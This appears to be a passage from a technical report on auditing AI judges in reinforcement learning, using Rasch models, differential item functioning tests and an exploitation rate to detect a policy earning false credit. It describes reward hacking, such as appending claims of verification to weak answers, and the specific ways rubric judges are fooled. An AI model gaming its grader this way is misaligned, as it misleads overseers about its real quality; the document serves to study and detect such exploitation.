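The average of $z^2$ over all of a rater's verdicts is the *outfit*. The *infit* weights this average toward close calls, where $P$ is near one half. Both should be about 1. Suppose a rater scores 20 responses, each with a 95% chance of passing. The model predicts one failure, which gives an outfit of 1. Two failures give 1.95. Linacre's rule of thumb accepts values between 0.5 and 1.5, though some testers use a narrower range.

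High values mean a rater's verdicts are erratic. Low values mean they are too predictable, which can happen when a rater keeps to the middle of the scale, copies a colleague, or lets one overall impression decide the score on every criterion (a *halo effect*).

The model can fit well even when the policy is exploiting the judge. If the judge overrates all late responses to the same degree, the interaction term absorbs the error and the residuals look normal. The residuals are more useful when the judge overrates only some late responses. If Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale had fitted such a model with human scores as the anchor, the refusals that cited invented rules would probably have stood out as passes with a very low predicted probability. An auditor can sort the judge's passes by $z^2$ to get a short list of responses to read.

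### Nine AI raters on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol ran the closest study to an anchored audit. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They held fixed the human estimates of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, then estimated where nine language models stood on the same scale. The main comparison used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

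A high rating here means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is less likely to flag a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human. Severity was −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. Given the same comment and question, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about 1.8 times as high for GPT-OSS 120B as for GPT-5.4. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52). Severity thus varies between models as well as between versions of one model, as Sunkavalli found with essay graders.

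Estimating a single severity for each model hid differences between the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Every model was more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than its general severity predicted, and most were less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models called it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. A policy trained against a judge like this could raise its total score mainly through the criteria on which the judge is lenient.

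They also put the ten questions in reverse order. The four least capable of the nine models became significantly stricter. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The larger factor equals 0.61 logits, more than half of the interaction in the invented run, even though every question's wording stayed almost the same. An auditor should therefore keep the criteria in the same order for every checkpoint.

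The part of the study most like a comparison of checkpoints used 5,990 comments and added a term for each pairing of model and targeted group. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. Without the human anchor, a bias shared by all nine models would have looked like a property of the comments.

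Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a scale from the models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments almost as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much harder on the models' scale. So a scale can correlate highly with human rankings even when the same score means something different on it. The comments were ordinary posts that nobody had optimised against the raters, so the study shows that AI raters differ measurably from people, but not that the Rasch model would detect a policy exploiting them.

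### What other item response studies add

The many-facet Rasch model belongs to *item response theory*, a family of models that explain each score by the properties of the work, the question and the rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used the Rasch model to test whether people and AI judges struggle with the same cases. Seventeen open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Eight people had already scored the same summaries. The study fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the AI scores. It then measured how far the scores for each summary and criterion were from the Rasch model's predictions, and called the average distance *residual hardness*.

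Human and AI estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.145 for residual hardness. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness. Noise may explain part of this gap, since an average over three or eight raters is a rough measure of how hard a case is. It is a less likely explanation for the differences between criteria. Consistency scores were hard, meaning above the group's median, in 74.7% of cases for the AI judges and 50.8% for the humans. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the AI judges and 57.3% for the humans. Judging consistency requires checking each claim against the article, and a policy could raise its score on this criterion by making claims that only sound right.

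Many audits will send experts only the responses on which AI judges disagree. The results suggest this would miss many cases that experts find hard, so part of the experts' sample should be chosen at random.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge gives stable measurements. Seven judges scored summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images on 20 criteria. Each judge used the original prompt and three trivially altered versions, with a few typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The paper fits a *graded response model* to the scores. Unlike the Rasch model, this gives each prompt its own *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the scores separate good work from bad.

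They set two requirements. First, the spread in estimated quality among items with the same score had to be nearly the same under all four prompts, with a coefficient of variation of at most 0.10. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to come from differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on six of the 20 criteria, and no judge met the first on any image criterion. More detailed instructions often helped. GPT-4o's coefficient for the naturalness of a conversation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step.

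Choi and colleagues estimate quality from the judge's own scores before they compare it with human ratings. A judge that reliably overrates confident nonsense could therefore meet both requirements. The test can help reject an unstable judge before an audit, but passing it is not evidence that the judge's scores are right.

### Do AI judges break the model's assumptions?

The Rasch model assumes that the errors remaining after accounting for quality, difficulty and severity are unrelated. AI judges often make the same mistakes, as the panel of nine judges with two effective votes showed. The model can then treat a shared mistake as quality and give standard errors that are too small.

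Resampling by prompt corrects the standard errors but not the mistaken estimate of quality. A better defence is to limit the raters to the training judge and either an answer key or experts who check the work, so that overlap among AI judges cannot affect the analysis. The auditor can still include other AI judges if the scale is anchored to the trusted measure and each of those judges has its own checkpoint terms.

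When no trusted measure exists, changing the judging conditions can expose some of the errors that judges share. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) fitted a similar model to panels of five to 17 judges on five benchmarks. On three benchmarks, the judges also saw the two candidate answers in reverse order, and on two of those three they also received altered instructions. They combined three warning signs into one risk score: an unclear overall preference, a judge's confidence that the other judges' answers didn't support, and verdicts that changed with the conditions. In one case the panel unanimously chose the answer that people had not preferred, but its verdicts were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers.

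On a set of multiple-choice questions, the panel's majority was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. The score also beat four simpler ones at finding errors when at least 80% of the judges agreed. But Ba and colleagues say that their model estimates the panel's consensus, which may be wrong. If a trick fools every judge regardless of answer order or instruction wording, the risk score can stay low. A policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge may well find such tricks.

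The halo effect breaks the same assumption within a single judge. If a polished opening leads the judge to pass all ten criteria, the ten verdicts are close to one verdict repeated. Unusually low infit can be a sign of this, though it has other possible causes. One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. Sachdeva and Boudol tried this with eight of their models. The order of severity stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.85), but MiniMax M2.5's tendency to flag rose by 0.63 logits. Switching from one call to ten partway through an audit would therefore produce a false shift in leniency for some judges.

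Cong and colleagues checked whether violated assumptions explained their results. In one test they added a term for each rater and criterion, and in another they removed every rater with an infit or outfit outside 0.5 to 1.5. Human and AI hardness remained only weakly related in both tests. That supports their conclusion, but their summaries came from systems that had not trained against any of the judges.

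The Rasch model's most important assumption for the invented run is that all raters have equal discrimination, meaning that they separate good work from bad equally sharply. Some analysts, including Choi and Ba, prefer models that estimate discrimination. Rasch's followers usually keep the simpler model and treat poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the rater or the question. Neither approach is enough for an audit with only two raters and four pass rates.

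If the independent measure errs at random on a third of the good responses and a third of the deficient ones, as in the earlier example, the judge's rise from 50% to 80% may come entirely from better responses. The anchored model would still assign 0.981 logits to the judge's leniency. The auditor can rule this out only by estimating the independent measure's error rates on responses of known quality from both checkpoints.

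## Testing rubric criteria for differential item functioning

When a many-facet Rasch model shows that a judge is more lenient towards late responses, the leniency may be spread over the whole rubric or come from a single criterion. Testing companies have a similar problem with individual exam questions, so they check each one for *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item shows DIF when members of two groups who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of passing it. The statistics for detecting DIF need little more than a table of counts.

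As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run DIF tests across the checkpoints of a training run. This use is a proposal, although testers have relied on the statistics since the 1980s.

### Why a difference in pass rates isn't DIF

One group can do better than another on every item without any DIF. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, give an example in which the examinees are language models. They analysed HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507. But when the researchers compared models with similar overall tendencies to refuse, none of the 398 requests showed significant DIF between the two groups. The closed models refused more often in general, and no single request stood out. (With only 81 models in the analysis, small effects could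 have gone unnoticed.)

In an audit, the rubric criteria are the items and the checkpoints are the groups. The auditor matches responses on an independent measure of quality, called the *matching variable*. The checkpoint under examination, here step 400, is the *focal* group, and the one it is compared with, here step 0, is the *reference* group.

Many rubrics have criteria written for only one prompt, which makes it hard to collect enough responses for a DIF analysis. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, say that such an analysis needs at least hundreds of examinees per group for each item. To get that many, the auditor can sample hundreds of responses to one prompt from each checkpoint, or group similar criteria from different prompts, such as all those that require checking the result. Grouping requires less sampling but can hide a problem that affects only some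 of the criteria in the group.

### The worked table

Suppose the rubric in the invented run includes the criterion "The response checks its result" for all 300 prompts. Experts who don't know which checkpoint wrote a response grade its reasoning as low, middle or high. These grades cover only reasoning, so they can improve faster than the independent measure's overall pass rate, which rose from 50% to 60%. The table shows how often the training judge credited the criterion.

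| Expert grade | Step 0: credited / not credited | Step 400: credited / not credited | Credit rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 / 112 | 30 / 30 | 20% → 50% | 4.0 |
| Middle | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 | 50% → 80% | 4.0 |
| High | 45 / 15 | 126 / 14 | 75% → 90% | 3.0 |
| All | 123 / 177 | 236 / 64 | 41.0% → 78.7% | 5.3 |

The reasoning earned 140 high grades at step 400, up from 60 at step 0. That improvement alone would raise the credit rate. But at every grade, the judge also credits responses from step 400 more often than those from step 0, which better reasoning can't explain if the grades are accurate.

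The *Mantel-Haenszel* procedure, which Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted for test items, combines the grades into one odds ratio. At grade $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of step-400 responses with and without credit, let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same numbers for step 0, and let $T_k$ be the total. Then

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / T_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / T_k} = \frac{16.8 + 20 + 9.45}{4.2 + 5 + 3.15} \approx 3.75$$

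For responses with the same grade, the odds of credit are about 3.75 times as high at step 400 as at step 0. Without matching on grade, the odds ratio is 5.3.

ETS converts the odds ratio to its *delta* scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by 2.35:

$$2.35 \times \ln 3.75 \approx 3.1$$

(ETS's own formula has a minus sign because it puts the reference group's odds on top. The result is the same, and a positive delta favours the focal group.) ETS then sorts items into three classes:

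| Class | Size of delta | Statistical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | below 1, or any size that isn't significant | none |
| B, intermediate | at least 1 | significantly different from 0, but not large enough for C |
| C, large | at least 1.5 | significantly greater than 1 |

If all 600 verdicts were independent, the standard error of delta would be about 0.47 and the 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 4.0, so the criterion is clearly in class C. But both checkpoints answered the same prompts, so the auditor should again resample whole prompts to get the standard error. For comparison with a Rasch analysis, Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives the class boundaries as 0.43 and 0.64 logits, and the worked example is at 1.32 logits.

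Such values are rare in professionally written tests. Among the roughly 42,000 school-test items that Maeda and Lu studied, the differences between girls and boys had a standard deviation of 0.52 delta units, and only 1.2% of items reached 1.5 in either direction. The item writers had tried to avoid DIF, though, and nobody yet knows what size of difference is normal between two checkpoints.

A criterion outside class C may still have differential item functioning. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has a low detection rate even in large samples. With the standard error in the worked example, a criterion whose true delta is 2.0 would land in class C about 68% of the time, and one at exactly 1.5 only about 28% of the time. A testing company can replace a doubtful question, but an auditor who misses an exploited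 criterion may approve a bad checkpoint, so the estimate and its interval are more useful here than the class letter.

For criteria with several score levels instead of a yes or no, Maeda and Lu divide the average difference in score between matched groups by the pooled standard deviation. A statistically significant effect falls in class B from 0.17 and in class C from 0.25.

### Dividing the rise into two parts

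An odds ratio of 3.75 doesn't tell developers how much of the 37.7-point rise in the credit rate they should worry about. The *standardisation index*, which Neil Dorans and Edward Kulick developed at ETS, gives an answer in percentage points. It takes the difference in credit rates at each grade and weights it by the focal group's share of responses with that grade, $w_k$:

$$\sum_k w_k\,(P_{400,k} - P_{0,k}) = 0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.33 \times 0.30 + 0.47 \times 0.15 \approx 0.23$$

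If the judge had credited the step-400 responses at the step-0 rate for their grade, it would have credited 167 of the 300, or 55.7%. Better reasoning therefore accounts for the 14.7-point rise from 41.0% to 55.7%. Differences in grade don't explain the other 23.0 points, from 55.7% to 78.7%.

The split depends on the weights. With the step-0 mix of grades, the unexplained part is 27.0 points and the explained part is 10.7. The split changes because step 0 had more low-grade responses, and the judge's credit rate rose most on those. The focal weights suit an audit better because they reflect the responses the policy writes now, but the auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results.

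### When the effect depends on quality

The odds ratios at the three grades were 4.0, 4.0 and 3.0. Testers call DIF *uniform* when the odds ratio is the same at every level of quality, and these three are close enough that chance could explain the difference. A judge's errors needn't be so regular. Suppose that, with 100 responses in every cell of the comparison, a judge credits low-quality responses 20% of the time at step 0 and 40% at step 400, while its credit rate for high-quality responses falls from 80% to 60%. The policy might have learned to end weak answers with "I have verified this", and might have made the real checks in its strong answers too brief for the judge to notice. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

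$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{40 \times 80 + 60 \times 20}{60 \times 20 + 40 \times 80} = 1$$

so delta is exactly zero. (The totals $T_k$ are equal here and cancel.) Yet the judge has doubled its credit rate for weak answers.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure isn't designed to detect this *non-uniform* DIF, as *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) points out. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers had proposed a more general method in 1990, using logistic regression. Let $P$ be the chance of credit, $Q$ the response's quality, and $G$ equal 1 for step 400 and 0 for step 0:

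$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Q + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 QG$$

*Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression* (Paek, 2009) presents the method as three nested models. The smallest has quality as its only predictor. Adding $\beta_2 G$ allows the late checkpoint a constant advantage across quality levels, and adding $\beta_3 QG$ lets that advantage vary with quality. If the largest model fits significantly better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. In the example with a delta of zero, $\beta_3$ would be strongly negative.

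Logistic regression also doesn't require the auditor to divide quality into a few levels, which is useful if the independent measure is finely graded. But it assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with quality. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared methods in 384 simulated conditions and found logistic regression and a third procedure, *simultaneous item bias* (SIB), equally powerful at detecting non-uniform DIF. An auditor could use Mantel-Haenszel for the main estimate and logistic regression to check that opposite errors at different quality levels haven't cancelled out.

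### Matching on the judge's own total

The judge's total could serve as the matching variable, since expert grades for 600 responses are expensive and the judge has already scored every criterion. Exam testers similarly compare candidates who have equal total scores. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, cites a proof by Holland and Thayer that supports this practice under the Rasch model. If every question works the same way for both groups, the Mantel-Haenszel test on the total score will show no DIF.

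In an audit, matching responses on total score hides leniency that applies equally to every criterion. Suppose the judge becomes one logit more lenient towards late responses on all ten criteria. In the Rasch model, this has exactly the same effect as making the late responses one logit better. The auditor therefore matches each late response with a better early response that has the same total. The two have the same chance of credit on each criterion, so delta is zero for all ten.

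A primer by ETS describes the usual precaution against this circularity, called *purification* or refinement. The tester runs a preliminary DIF analysis, removes the items with high DIF from the total, and matches on what remains.

Purification works only if some items are clean and the preliminary analysis identifies them. If all ten criteria are inflated equally, it finds nothing to remove. If nine are inflated by one logit and the judge still scores the tenth as before, purification makes the matching worse. The tenth criterion appears to disadvantage late responses, with a delta of about −2.1, just as the one accurate measure looks faulty among nine fooled judges in the unanchored Rasch model. Purification therefore removes the tenth criterion, leaving the auditor to match on the nine inflated ones.

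In ordinary testing, purification is usually worth doing. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated 40 conditions and found that purification, which they call refinement, generally gave better results when all the DIF ran in one direction. Skipping it gave only slightly better results when DIF in favour of one group balanced DIF in favour of the other, so they recommend refinement when the pattern is unknown. An auditor who has only the judge's scores can follow that advice and learn which criteria rose more than the rest, but the test can't show whether the rest rose because the policy improved or because it exploited the judge.

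On HarmBench, the number of requests that showed DIF depended heavily on the matching variable. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the benchmark's overall score, 13 of the 398 requests showed DIF. When they instead matched separately within direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one did. Perhaps the 13 flags arose because the overall score mixed different skills. But the narrower scores were calculated from the items being tested, so they could have absorbed real differences between the developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge.

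In *Constructed-Response DIF Evaluations for Mixed-Format Tests*, Moses, Liu and colleagues tried 14 matching variables on the written-answer questions of three testing programmes and found that different methods could produce different patterns of DIF. A developer who tries several matching variables after the run can probably find one that shows no DIF for a checkpoint they favour. The auditor should therefore commit to one variable in advance and report results from any others as checks.

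### Matching with a noisy measure

An independent measure avoids the circularity, but its random error produces false alarms when the policy has truly improved.

Suppose an early and a late response both get a high grade. High quality was less common at step 0, so the early response is more likely to owe its grade to luck. If the late response's true quality is higher on average, it deserves credit more often, and the test will mistake this for DIF. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, the average true quality of responses with observed quality $x$ in group $g$ is

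$$\mu_g + \rho\,(x - \mu_g)$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's average and $\rho$ is the measure's *reliability*, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects true differences. Subtracting one group from the other at the same $x$ leaves

$$(1-\rho)(\mu_{400} - \mu_0)$$

If reliability is 0.8 and the true gain is 0.5 standard deviations, responses with matching scores still differ by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ standard deviations in true quality.

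How much this matters depends on how strongly quality affects credit. Suppose each standard deviation of quality raises the log-odds of credit by 1.5. The leftover difference then creates 0.15 logits of false DIF, or 0.35 delta units, which is far below class B but can still be statistically significant. With 300 responses per checkpoint and a standard error of about 0.20 logits, a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about 12% of the time. With 3,000 responses per checkpoint, it would raise one about two-thirds of the time, because more data shrinks the standard error but not the false DIF.

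A less reliable measure and a larger gain can produce a large delta from noise alone. If the reliability is 0.6 and the policy improves by 1.5 standard deviations, the leftover difference is 0.6 standard deviations. On the same assumption about credit, that is 2.1 delta units, enough to make the judge appear to be in class C even if it has made no new kind of error.

The false DIF in the worked table is roughly the rise in the average grade (0.53 levels) times the increase in log-odds per level (about 1.2) times $(1-\rho)/\rho$. At a reliability of $\rho = 0.8$, noise accounts for about 0.16 of the 1.32 logits. Noise could account for all 1.32 only if the reliability were about one third. An auditor can estimate the reliability by having a second expert regrade some of the responses, and should report how low the reliability would have to be for noise to explain the result.

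Grading every response twice also improves the matching. If each grade has a reliability of 0.8, the average of two independent grades has a reliability of 0.89, which nearly halves the leftover difference. The SIB procedure instead adjusts each group's observed scores for measurement error before comparing them.

Broad quality levels cause a similar problem. *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Allen and Donoghue, 1992) compares *thin* matching, where each score is its own level, with *thick* matching, which pools neighbouring scores. The worked table uses thick levels. If the auditor had pooled the low and middle grades as well, the odds ratio would have been 4.2 instead of 3.75, because the late responses in the pooled level are mostly middle-grade and the early ones mostly low-grade. Using five grades might lower the ratio somewhat below 3.75. But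 thinner levels contain fewer responses, and a level with responses from only one checkpoint adds nothing to the comparison.

Noise and broad levels exaggerate DIF when quality has improved and conceal it when quality has declined. Experts who are themselves impressed by the late style would also conceal DIF, because they would grade weak late responses too highly and the auditor would match these with better early ones.

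### When the policy has improved at the criterion itself

Even when responses are matched accurately, a flagged criterion doesn't prove that the judge is at fault. The experts graded reasoning as a whole, and checking the result is only one part of that. A policy might have learned to check its results while improving less at other kinds of reasoning. Late responses would then deserve credit for checking more often than early ones with the same grade, and the test would flag the criterion even though the judge scores it correctly.

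A test item can show DIF without being unfair, which is a familiar difficulty in schools. If two groups have equal overall ability but differ in geometry, for example, a geometry question will show DIF. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of test items and then identified the words that drove the predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover, so Maeda and Lu warn against removing flagged items automatically.

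An auditor can resolve the ambiguity by having the experts score the same criterion, then calculating the standardisation index once from the judge's verdicts and once from the experts'. If the experts' credit rate at equal quality rises by 5 points and the judge's by 23, then 5 points of the unexplained rise are probably real, and the other 18 are the difference between the judge and the experts. Deciding whether a response contains a real check is often quicker than grading its reasoning, so the extra verdicts may not take much time. They can also be used to calculate an exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that is false.

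With ten criteria and several pairs of checkpoints, some flags will occur by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of those flags could be false. The auditor should therefore correct the thresholds for the number of tests and test every criterion, including those that seem unproblematic.

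### Precedents in essay scoring

The closest work in education concerns e-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer, which calculates a score from measurable features of the writing. *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (Zhang, Dorans and colleagues, 2017) extended DIF analysis from test items to these features. A feature functions differentially if two groups of writers differ on it even when their essays are equally good, as measured, for example, by human raters' scores.

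In an audit, the features could be response length, the number of headings or whether the response ends by claiming to have checked the answer. Suppose 30% of the middle-grade responses at step 0 end with such a claim, and 85% do at step 400. The claim is then an obvious possible explanation for why the criterion was flagged. But a feature can change without affecting the score, so this comparison only suggests what to test by experiment.

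Automated scorers have also overvalued or undervalued whole groups of writers. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) investigated notable differences between e-rater's scores and human scores for certain demographic groups on the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants. They also studied *shell text*, generic passages that candidates can prepare and fit into almost any essay. Shell text resembles the stock phrases that a policy learns to write for a judge, although candidates, unlike the policy, don't get thousands of scored attempts.

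A scorer can be about equally lenient toward different groups. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model to score American school essays and compared its scores with those of human raters on 2,000 essays. The model scored all five racial and ethnic groups higher than the human raters did, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. Leniency that is the same at both checkpoints would inflate the judge's scores throughout a run but explain little of their rise.

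### How close AI studies have come

DIF analysis has also been used to compare benchmark questions across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the items it tested from *MGSM*, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and 31.8% of those from *MMLU*, a general knowledge benchmark. Across both benchmarks, the average shift corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. DIF can evidently be large when language models are the examinees, but this study did not test them as judges.

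Sunkavalli applied the idea to judges, with two collections of essays as the groups. After purifying the human scale that linked the collections, Sunkavalli flagged five of 11 judges. Their severity relative to human raters shifted between the collections by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The collections differed in language, rubric and other ways, so Sunkavalli treats the figures as exploratory. Choi and colleagues suggest that future work use DIF to study judges' preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. *Autorubric* compared two checkpoints without matching the responses on quality.

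The nearest relative of a DIF test across checkpoints is a check in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). The method uses responses with trusted labels to learn a function $f$ that converts a judge's score $S$, together with other information $X$ such as the prompt, into an estimate of true quality $Y$. For each new policy $\pi'$, it then tests whether the average error is still zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

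The check can fail even when the prompts are identical, because the new policy may write in a style the judge treats differently. If the check fails, the paper advises recalibrating or making no claim about the policy's level of quality.

The DIF test and this check both look for a change in the relation between score and quality, but they can point in opposite directions because the test compares judge scores at equal quality and the check compares quality at equal judge scores. If low, middle and high grades in the worked table count as 0, 1 and 2, responses with credit at step 0 average 1.14 and those without average 0.45. Applying these averages to step 400 predicts a mean quality of 0.99, but the actual mean is 1.27. The old calibration therefore understates the late policy's quality, even though the judge gives late responses credit more often than early ones at every grade. This happens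 because good responses are more common at step 400, both among those with credit and among those without. The upward correction is right for estimating how good the policy has become, but an auditor who took it as evidence against exploitation would miss the 23 points that the DIF test leaves unexplained.

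## Measuring how much newly earned credit is false

A DIF test can show that a judge gives late responses credit too easily, but not which credits are false. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI looked for false credits one criterion at a time, measuring what share of a policy's newly earned credit a panel of stronger judges would refuse.

### The exploitation rate

The study trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and the evaluation panel graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge. The panel's three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, came from different companies.

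A criterion is *newly credited* if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint after refusing it at the previous one. Let $n_c$ be 1 if criterion $c$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, let $u_c$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let $w_c$ be its weight in the rubric. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, n_c\, u_c}{\sum_c w_c\, n_c}$$

The rate counts only new credit because false credit that the judge was already giving can't explain a rise in its scores.

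The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if all three panel members reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, which is right as long as the panel's joint rejections are correct. They compared those rejections with expert verdicts on other models' responses, and the agreement score was about 80 out of 100. But the strong training judge also scored about 80 on its own, so when it gives a credit that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong. Rubric judges from different companies also often make the same errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

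### What the four runs showed

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter medical policies trained against the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave them higher scores overall.

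A starting rate of 39% is less alarming when compared with the weak judge's errors before training. At that point, 10.3% of all its medical verdicts were false credits, and the panel credited the untrained policy with only about 29% of the criteria. On those figures, about a third of the credit the weak judge gave was already false.

The medical policy also improved under the weak judge, at least for a while. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at 0.36. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, which used a different grader. That score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text reports the loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but the figure calculated from its scores is 19%. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350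 and stayed close to that level.

Each configuration ran only once, so nobody knows how much these trajectories would vary across random seeds. Gupta and Joshi list the study among several central results in the field with this weakness.

### How the judges went wrong

To find out why the judges gave false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each training judge's explanation with the panel's and write a one-sentence diagnosis. A smaller model then sorted the diagnoses for all 53,447 cases into three kinds.

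- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. In most of these cases, the criterion asked for both A and B and the response supplied only one.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the response only implies, or accepts a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion requires.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

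The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. GPT-5.4 was instructed to explain why the training judge had failed, so its diagnoses depend on the panel having been right.

In 32.9% of all the cases, the response missed one of two required parts, so splitting such criteria in two might prevent many errors. Splitting them would also change what the rubric rewards, because a response that names a drug but omits the dose would legitimately earn half the credit, while the original criterion was meant to give it none.

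### A rate can rise without more exploitation

Suppose that between two checkpoints a policy gains 60 true credits and 40 false ones. The exploitation rate is 40%. Later, the true gains shrink to 20 while the false gains stay at 40:

$$\frac{40}{40+60} = 40\% \qquad\qquad \frac{40}{40+20} \approx 67\%$$

The policy is gaining false credit no faster than before, yet the rate has risen by almost exactly as much as it did in medicine under the weak judge. True gains were shrinking in that run too. The panel's score rose by 0.053 in the first 50 steps, by 0.007 between steps 150 and 200, and hardly at all after step 250. Some of the climb from 39% to 65% therefore probably happened because the policy had run out of real improvements. The rate alone can't show whether the rest is growing exploitation, but it may well be, because Mahmoud and colleagues also say that training produced more false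 credits of each kind.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and miss an increase in false credit. If false gains double from 40 to 80 and true gains double from 60 to 120, the rate stays at 40%. The auditor should therefore report both counts next to the rate.

A slightly inconsistent judge can produce a high exploitation rate even when the policy and its responses haven't changed. Suppose there are 3,000 criteria, of which the responses truly meet 900. The judge scores the same responses twice, each time getting a random 5% of the verdicts wrong. On the second scoring, it will newly credit about 43 criteria that the responses meet and 100 that they don't, so the exploitation rate is 70%. The rate is that high only because most of the criteria are unmet, so most of the verdicts that can flip to a credit are on those criteria.

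Some judges change their verdicts on regrading much more often than others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 rubric items five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Consistency also depends on how the rubric is worded. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5's verdicts varied over five gradings on 2% of the items written by one model and 9% of those written by another. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, and found agreement of 0.70 to 0.83 between two passes with the same rubric, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 for Gemma-4-31B. Those rubrics mostly used rating scales, which leave more room for disagreement than a yes or no.

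The policy also adds randomness, because it writes a new response to each prompt at every checkpoint. An auditor can measure both effects together by sampling two sets of responses from the same checkpoint and calculating the exploitation rate between them. This rate is the baseline, and only false credit above it needs explaining.

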